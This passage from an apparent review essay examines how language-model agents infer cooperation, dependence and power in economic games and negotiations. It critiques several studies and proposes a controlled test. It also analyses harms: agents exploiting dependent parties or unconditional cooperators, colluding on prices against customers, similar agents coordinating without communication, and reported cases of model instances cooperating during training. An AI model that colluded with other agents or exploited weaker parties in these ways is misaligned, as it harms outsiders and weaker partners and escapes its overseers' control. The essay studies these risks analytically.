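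Larger groups also cooperated when each agent could see what every other agent had produced. When the agents saw only the sum, their play became somewhat erratic, although a firm's payoff depends on the others only through that sum. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents are not entirely rational, which may be too harsh because this condition also seems to have hidden the number of firms. An agent can calculate its best response from the sum alone, but it needs the number of firms to calculate an equal share of the cooperative total of 7.5. A fairer test would hide individual outputs but reveal the number of firms.

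Yao and colleagues also made two firms increasingly unequal by widening the gap between their values of $b_i$. While the gap was small, the agents kept producing similar amounts. Beyond some point they switched abruptly to selfish best responses. The paper describes both findings without giving rates, so we can't tell how sharp or consistent the switch was. Its example prompt for a related game also included instructions on how to cooperate and to punish exploitation, which makes the cooperation weaker evidence of what the agents had worked out for themselves.

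### A response triggered by two words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined the internal workings of models as the models played the prisoner's dilemma. Three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The researchers then disguised the game in stages. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

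| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models' steady cooperation thus depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". To find the mechanism, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos converted the internal state after each layer of Llama-3-8B into a probability of cooperating. Defection was more likely through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, before the last layer cut it to 39%. The late rise disappeared when the choices had neutral labels. They then set the strength of a single direction in one layer's activity. Raising that strength moved the probability of cooperating smoothly from 0 to over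 92%, which is strong evidence that this direction can control the choice.

They made these interventions only in the small model, which mostly defects anyway, so their explanation of the larger models' cooperation is indirect. They also argue that the size of the last layer's correction matches how three models play when reasoning step by step. That argument depends on an error, because they treat Llama 70B's distance of 0 from equilibrium as full cooperation, although they define 0 as equilibrium play and 2 as full cooperation.

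Removing the trigger words didn't show that the models could play strategically either. In 48 random games with neutral labels, Qwen 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and Llama 70B in none. All four models are old, but testers should still use both neutral and familiar labels before concluding that a cooperative model understands the game.

### Differences between providers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games with neutral, randomised labels. Coordination scores were fairly similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in the ability to read a payoff description are therefore unlikely to explain most of this gap.

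It also overstates the difference between providers, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per condition, while the smaller ones also played each other. Among the frontier models, which faced the same kind of opponents, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro about 56% and GPT-5.4 48%. Those gaps are still too large to assume that one model's results apply to another. Results may not apply to successive versions either. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash.

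An agent that responds to the structure of a game isn't always good for its partner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine, but never in round ten, when no punishment could follow. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A partner would do better with Claude, even though an invariance test would score Gemini higher for responding to the end of the game.

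### Whether teammates rely on each other

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured cooperation by what teammates do for each other. They list every action's preconditions and effects. Two actions are interdependent if the first player's action brings about a condition that the second player's later action needs:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k})$$

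The interdependence is *constructive* if the object involved ends up in the finished goal and doesn't just go back and forth. For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter, and the other picks it up and adds it to a soup that the team serves.

The experiment used Overcooked, a cooking game, and four agents that other researchers had designed to work with unfamiliar partners. After a pilot, 31 people played with them in two kitchens, one where the players had to pass ingredients to make any soup and one where each player could do everything alone. In the table, a handover counts as ignored if a person did something the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion down, but the agent didn't build on it.

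| Agent | Reward, passing optional | Constructive interdependencies | Handovers ignored | Reward, passing required | Constructive interdependencies | Handovers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Where passing was optional, COLE's teams earned the highest reward of all with fewer than two constructive interdependencies per game. The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was only 0.19 in that kitchen, compared with 0.81 where passing was required. The higher correlation is unsurprising, because every soup in the second kitchen needs handovers, so counting handovers is close to counting soups. The counts in the "ignored" column are probably too high, since people sometimes put an onion down just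 to free their hands.

The study shows convincingly that a good team score doesn't prove cooperation. When agents played with copies of themselves in the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both earned 120, although COLE's teams had over five times as many constructive interdependencies. The study doesn't show that more reliance would have been better. When Biswas and colleagues gave agents a bonus for these interdependencies during training, the agents relied on each other more, but their task reward stayed about the same.

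Deciding whether to rely on a teammate is like a stag hunt. If two cooks can make 8 soups separately, 9 if both follow a joint plan, and 4 if only one follows it, the plan is worth trying only if the partner is more than 80% likely to follow it. People are right to work alone when their partners are agents that ignore most handovers. The measure also doesn't count useful cooperation that involves no handover, such as staying out of the other cook's way.

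### A controlled test

None of these studies tests the whole chain from inference to benefit. The following design would test it for dependence, conflict and power. It uses four games, each defined by how a player's cooperation changes its own payoff and the other player's. The average payoff is 3 in every game.

| Game | Effect on own payoff | Effect on other's payoff | Dependence | Payoff correlation | Both cooperate | Both defect |
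|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | −2 | +4 | 80% | −0.8 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Less conflict | +2 | +4 | 80% | +0.8 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Less dependence | −4 | +2 | 20% | −0.8 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Agent has more power | −2 | +5 by agent, +3 by partner | Agent 69%, partner 86% | −0.82 | 3.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Each of the last three games changes one property of the dilemma, except that changing power also changes dependence, because one party's power is the other's dependence. No fixed action suits all four games. With an 80% chance of another round, the agent should reciprocate in the dilemma and the unequal game, but whatever the other party does, it should cooperate in the game with less conflict and defect in the game with less dependence.

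One copy of the agent reads records of twelve earlier rounds, three for each combination of actions, with a little noise in both players' payoffs. Choices alone wouldn't do, because a selfish player defects in both the dilemma and the low-dependence game. This copy writes a short report on the structure. A second copy then plays without seeing the records, and receives one of four things:

- **Own inference:** the first copy's report.
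- **Scrambled inference:** a report in the same format about one of the other three games.
- **Correct answer:** a report calculated from the true payoffs.
- **Nothing:** only the rules and the action labels.

The scrambled report matters because describing an interaction's structure can itself change an agent's behaviour. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios pushed models towards equilibrium play and away from the best joint outcome. An agent given its own report might therefore behave differently from one given no report, even if the report were worthless. Abdurahman and colleagues used generic profiles of a partner as a milder version of this control and found that they gave little benefit.

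The agent plays with 40 partners that its developers never used for training or tuning: ten that reciprocate, ten that always cooperate, ten that maximise their own payoff, and ten language models from other developers. Each partner plays the agent once in each of the 16 combinations of game and report, with no memory of earlier encounters, for a total of 640 encounters. The tester randomises the labels, their order and the payoff scale, and fixes the comparisons in advance, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) does for its prisoner's dilemma. In a follow-up with people, each person should play only once because they would remember earlier games.

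The accuracy of the first copy's reports measures inference, and guessing would identify the right game 25% of the time. First-round choices measure how the agent responds to a report, since payoffs from play haven't yet corrected a bad one. If the agent makes the same choices with its own report as with a scrambled one, its inference isn't affecting its behaviour. If it chooses badly even with a correct report, better inference won't help.

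The later rounds show how much the inference affects the payoffs. In the dilemma, an agent and a partner who both reciprocate can each expect a total of 20 points. If a scrambled report convinces the agent that there is little dependence, the agent defects throughout, and the expected totals fall to 14 for the agent and 8 for the partner. The tester should treat each partner as one observation, because rounds within a game aren't independent. If the standard deviation of a report's effect across partners is 1 point per round, 40 partners are enough to estimate the average effect to within about 0.3 points per round.

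The abrupt switch that Yao and colleagues observed is a reason to vary power in small steps as well. With these numbers, a self-interested agent should stop reciprocating once the partner's cooperation is worth less than 2.5 to it. An abrupt switch at 2.5 would make sense given the incentives, but a switch at 3.5 would end a relationship that is still profitable for the agent.

### Why total payoff can hide exploitation

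Suppose the agent and its partner both defect in the dilemma and get 2 each. The agent then persuades the partner to cooperate but still defects. The total payoff rises by 50%, from 4 to 6, but the partner's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

Mutual cooperation would have given a higher total in that example, but in other games the highest total requires one side to lose. If the two firms discussed earlier have $b_i$ values of 15 and 14 and each plays its best response, they get about 28.4 and 18.8, for a total of 47.2. The highest possible total is 56.25, but it requires the second firm to produce nothing, so that firm gets nothing unless the first pays it.

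Other group measures have the same weakness. In Borah's shared-pool experiment, the pool survived under a GPT-5 boss that took twice an equal share. With the extortioner described earlier, the two players together earn 94% of what they would get from mutual cooperation, but the extortioner keeps about two thirds of what they earn. A tester should therefore report each party's payoff separately and compare it with two others: its payoff without the agent's inference and its payoff from its outside option.

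Even the partners' average payoff can hide harm to some of them. Suppose better inference helps the agent cooperate with 30 of its 40 partners, raising their payoffs from 2 to 4 per round. It also helps the agent recognise and exploit the other ten, which always cooperate, so their payoffs fall from 4 to 0. The average payoff across all 40 partners still rises by half a point per round.

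## How the same ability can do harm

The inferences that help an agent find a fair trade can also help it identify who needs a trade too badly to refuse an unfair one. An agent that understands an interaction could exploit the weaker party, keep a bad arrangement going, or help its partners in ways that harm outsiders. Others can also deceive it, and some of its methods intrude on people's privacy.

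### Exploiting the dependent party

Suppose the microscope's owners and borrowers can share 100 if they agree, and the owners would get 40 without a deal. The owners' agent can make one final offer. It thinks the borrowers are equally likely to get 10 or 30 without a deal. If it offers 30, the borrowers will accept in either case and the owners will keep 70. If it offers 10, the owners will get 90 if the borrowers accept and 40 if they refuse, or 65 on average, so the agent offers 30. If it then learns that the borrowers would get only 10 without a deal, it will offer 10. The borrowers lose 20, the owners gain 20, and the total is still 100. Accurate information prevented trials in the contract dispute described earlier, but here the parties would have reached a deal anyway, so the only effect of the information is to move money to the stronger side.

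Some evidence suggests that better agents win at other people's expense. In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that people with less capable agents face significant losses against stronger ones. In simulated supply chains, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a gap of about 17 percentage points between stronger and weaker models from the same developer, and effects of 7 to 18 points when the two sides used models from different developers. Neither study shows that the winners won by detecting dependence.

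Other experiments suggest that language models make poor use of what they know about the other side. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the outside options and time pressure of simulated buyers and sellers. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could say what the other side wanted, but this knowledge didn't reliably guide their bargaining over several turns.

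That defence is temporary, because the same weakness stops agents from finding good trades and developers have good reason to fix it. A more durable defence is to control who receives the information. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one group, after a pair had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person confidentially and proposed new terms. The new terms replaced the original deal only if both people accepted them, and both did 87% of the time.

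A buyer with an urgent product launch has good reason to hide the deadline until the two sides agree on a price, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. The buyer can then reveal the deadline, and may find that the seller also wants to close quickly. Waiting protects the buyer less if the two will bargain again, because the seller can learn something about the buyer from a proposal to close by Friday.

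### Keeping an unfair arrangement going

This procedure does little for somebody who struck a bad bargain. Either side can keep the original deal, so a seller who charged too much has no reason to give the money back. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the new proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. People who had the AI's help were still more satisfied with their final deal, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and thought it fairer. That is a good result for strangers negotiating the sale of a domain name, but in a long relationship the added satisfaction could make people less likely to challenge poor terms.

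People sometimes challenge the terms of their cooperation through open conflict. Suppose the owners and borrowers divide 100 every week, with 65 going to the owners and 35 to the borrowers. Without cooperation, the owners would get 40 and the borrowers 10. If the borrowers refuse to cooperate for three weeks, each side loses 25 a week, or 75 over the three weeks. If the owners then give up another 10 a week, the borrowers recover their losses in eight weeks. Over the remaining 49 weeks of the year they gain 490, before subtracting the 75 they lost, so refusing is worth the risk if it has more than about a 15% chance of working. An agent that restored the old terms on the first day would save each side 75, but it would also take away the borrowers' best chance of improving those terms.

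Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often critical to sustaining cooperation. An agent that smoothed over every dispute would remove the threat of punishment that makes reciprocity work.

Agents should still help when people are in conflict. The three weeks cost the borrowers 71% of their usual income and the owners only 38%, so the borrowers may well have to give in first. An agent can help without taking sides on the terms by clearing up misunderstandings and proposing a temporary agreement with a date for renegotiation. It should also treat refusal as a legitimate choice. There is little experimental evidence on entrenchment, partly because most experiments end long before anybody could renegotiate.

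### Cooperating against outsiders

Price collusion is cooperation that benefits firms at their customers' expense. In the production game described earlier, two language-model agents raised both firms' payoffs by cutting their combined output from 10 units to 7.5. The game's payoff formula leaves out customers. If demand is linear, as the formula implies, customers' gains equal half the square of total output, so the cut reduces them from 50 to about 28. The customers' loss of about 22 is larger than the firms' combined gain of about 6.

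The agents have correctly inferred their interdependence and found the outcome that is best for both firms. An agent told to maximise joint benefit would recommend the cut unless its outcome matrix included the customers.

Dafoe and colleagues mention bidders who rig auctions and criminals who use reputation systems to trade safely. They also cite work in economics and law arguing that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even without explicit communication. Blocking messages between agents may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion, especially if the agents are similar. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* notes that similar agents may be able to predict each other well enough to cooperate with little communication.

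The agents' reason for cooperating also matters. An agent that helps a copy of itself because they share a goal should stop when their interests diverge, so rewarding it for exposing a cartel could lead it to do so. An agent that values its group for its own sake may keep cooperating even then. The same paper discusses incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training, often in ways that didn't maximise an individual instance's chance of completing its task. It warns that this behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the motive.

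### Faked weakness and faked goodwill

Any predictable response to power gives people a reason to misrepresent how much power they have. If an agent favours whichever party has the worse outside option, a party gains by hiding a good one to look weaker. If the agent uses Nash's bargaining solution instead, a party gains by exaggerating its outside option, since a better one would raise its share.

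A selfish partner can also fake goodwill, even to an agent that updates its beliefs carefully. The Bayesian Reciprocator described earlier gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3 whenever it believes there is more than a one-third chance that the partner is another Reciprocator. Suppose a selfish partner alternates between giving and refusing, starting with a gift. With the beliefs and error rate used earlier, each gift raises the Reciprocator's estimate from 50% to 66%, and each refusal returns it to 50%. The estimate never drops below one third, so the Reciprocator always gives. Over two turns each, the selfish partner gains 5 and the Reciprocator gains 1, whereas honest cooperation would have given them 4 each.

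The trick works because the Reciprocator's list of possible types doesn't include such a player, so it treats every refusal as an accident. But if accidents happen 2.5% of the time, five or more refusals in ten turns would occur about twice in a million cases. An agent should therefore check whether *any* of its explanations fits the record, as well as which one fits best.

An agent should also rely on signals that a partner can fake only by giving something up. The selfish partner had to make real gifts, so the Reciprocator still came out slightly ahead. A friendly tone requires no such sacrifice. Even a record of good behaviour that did require sacrifice is limited evidence when the stakes rise, because somebody could behave well over small amounts to cheat over a large one.

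### When one mistake costs more than the other

An agent that is too suspicious can provoke a conflict, and one that is too trusting can invite exploitation. How sure it should be before it cooperates depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *L* be what it loses by trusting an exploitative party instead of protecting itself, and *G* what it loses by protecting itself against a cooperative one. If *p* is the probability that the other party is cooperative, trust is the better choice when

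$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Suppose the booking assistant can either share its team's plans or hide them and hold extra slots in reserve. If the other team is cooperative, hiding the plans loses 1 unit of value through poor coordination. It also leads the other team to hold slots in reserve, which loses another 3. Misplaced suspicion therefore loses 4 units, or only 1 if the other team never notices. The table shows how sure the assistant should be that the other team is cooperative.

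| What the assistant puts at risk | Loss if the other team exploits it | Threshold if suspicion provokes a response | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| A week of bookings | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| The team's only sample | 36 | 90% | 97% |

The threshold rises with what the assistant puts at risk and falls when suspicion is likely to cause trouble. High stakes alone don't justify suspicion. If both potential losses are ten times larger, the threshold stays the same, unless one of them would be ruinous.

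Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) give figures for a similar calculation in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*. They had GPT-4o write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, then played the strategies against one another. With their basic prompt, the average payoffs per round were:

| Own strategy | Against a cooperative strategy | Against an aggressive strategy |
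|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 1.81 |

Fighting a cooperative opponent scored 0.91 lower than cooperating with it, while cooperating with an aggressive opponent scored only 0.26 lower than fighting it. The cooperative strategy was therefore better whenever the opponent was more than about 22% likely to be cooperative. With two more elaborate prompts, it was better against both kinds of opponent. However, GPT-4o is now old, and a 1,000-round game gives a cooperative player plenty of time to defend itself, which a single large transfer would not.

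The table also shows how a mistaken belief in conflict can sustain itself. Once both sides are aggressive, each gets 1.81, and either would get only 1.55 if it alone changed. The agent would then see a hostile partner and conclude that its belief was correct. Before counting a hostile reply as evidence of conflict, it should consider how a cooperative partner would have reacted to the same treatment.

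### Skills that serve both purposes

Dafoe and colleagues argue that many cooperative skills are dual-use. Understanding what somebody needs helps an agent offer it or threaten to withhold it. Learning to send messages that others believe also helps an agent lie, and learning to make credible promises helps it make credible threats. Training an agent to cooperate may therefore make it better at coercion.

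They nevertheless suggest that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as two chess players who train equally hard don't gain on each other. The paper also points out that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones.

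The second argument is the more important one, and it depends heavily on the skills being widely shared. In the consumer-market simulations, the skills weren't widely shared, and people with weaker agents lost money. The first argument is also little reassurance to customers in the production game, whose secondary losses were more than three times the firms' gains.

Dafoe and colleagues also propose looking for skills that are disproportionately useful for joint benefit. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that take no resources to send, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Others are trusted mediators, hardware that can verify observations, and commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts. The last column below applies this idea to the skills an agent uses to infer and respond to interdependence; the first two rows extend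 their proposal.

| Skill | Use for joint benefit | Use for coercion | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring priorities | Finds trades across issues | Shows what to withhold | Only a confidential mediator knows both sides' priorities |
| Inferring outside options | Avoids offers the other side must refuse | Allows the lowest offer it will accept | A mediator checks that a deal is possible without revealing the options |
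| Communicating | Coordinates plans | Deceives | Listeners can ignore or verify messages |
| Committing | Makes promises credible | Makes threats credible | All parties have to sign |

Preferring these forms makes sense, but none is safe in every setting. People can ignore a misleading message only if they realise it is misleading. A contract signed by every member would be very useful to a cartel. The proposal therefore does more to reduce coercion between the parties than to protect anyone else.

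### Reading faces and voices

People can choose what to say in a negotiation, but they have less control over their facial expressions and tone of voice. An agent that analyses these may learn something they decided not to reveal, such as how badly they need the deal. It may also be wrong, since the best classifier of perceived power and conflict described earlier did only slightly better than guessing. The agent would therefore be intruding for very little benefit, particularly when asking people is simpler and lets them decide what to share.

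The EU's AI Act bans some of this analysis. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes, shows that the wording of the ban stayed the same.

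The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture and typing patterns, so it does not cover inferences from written text. The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include recruitment and self-employed people. One of their examples of a prohibited system infers emotions from video calls to prevent conflict within a team, so aiming to promote cooperation does not exempt a system from the ban.

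Perceived conflict and perceived power are beliefs about a situation, and the Act doesn't name either. But under the guidelines, companies can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and inferences about intentions are also covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* disagrees about intentions, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions them but the ban itself doesn't. It is therefore unsettled whether a system may infer from an employee's face that they are about to break an agreement. The table gives a reasonable reading of the current rules, though courts could decide otherwise.

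| Inference | Likely status under the ban |
|---|---|
| Anger, from an employee's voice | Prohibited |
| Perceived conflict, from faces and voices in a work meeting | Probably prohibited if it relies on signs of anger or hostility, otherwise uncertain |
| Perceived power, from the same recording | Uncertain, but further from an emotion |
| Either perception, from written messages or booking records | Outside the ban |
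| Either perception, from a customer's voice | Outside the ban |

An inference that falls outside the ban can still be unlawful. Emotion recognition elsewhere counts as high-risk, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus delayed the obligations for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data protection law applies too. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, partly because employees are in a subordinate position.

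The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that several respondents to a consultation wanted to extend the ban to other sensitive settings, such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this but flagged the issue for further consideration.

### Which safeguards help

Limits on use probably offer the most protection, because they still work when people are too weak to object. For example, under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use emotion recognition to train an employee, provided that the results never reach human resources and don't affect the employee's job. Similarly, an agent that learns a party's outside option while mediating should never pass it to the other side or use it in a later negotiation. Compliance is hard to check because a party can't see where its information goes. An outside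 auditor would therefore need access to the system, especially if one company runs both the mediator and the other side's agent.

The AI Act also prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This might cover an agent that pressures somebody in debt into a ruinous contract, but probably not one that gets a few extra microscope slots from a team with no alternative.

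The people who most need protection are the least able to withhold consent. A team that can't refuse a 3 a.m. slot probably can't refuse to let the owners' agent analyse its messages either. The Act seems to reflect this problem, since its ban on inferring emotions at work has no exception for consent, although its new ban on AI-generated intimate images does.

People can't object to an inference they don't know about, so most other safeguards depend on disclosure. An agent should say whom it works for, what evidence it uses and what it is trying to estimate. It shouldn't publish its exact scoring rule, because people would then know what to fake.

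None of this protects outsiders, because two firms can disclose everything to each other and still consent to a plan that raises their customers' prices. Before recommending a joint plan, an agent should ask where the gain comes from. If the gain comes from people who have no say in the plan, or if the agent can't tell, the agent should refer the decision to someone responsible for those people, such as a regulator or a manager above both teams.

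People also need a way to contest what an agent infers about them. Even the romantic partners in the daily-life study often saw different amounts of conflict in the same situation, so honest disagreements with an agent will be common. But some challenges will be dishonest, so the agent shouldn't simply accept what people say about themselves. It could offer them a choice that would reveal their priorities, or ask them to show evidence of an outside option to a confidential mediator. Until the disagreement is resolved, the agent should act only in ways it can reverse, such as holding a disputed slot open.
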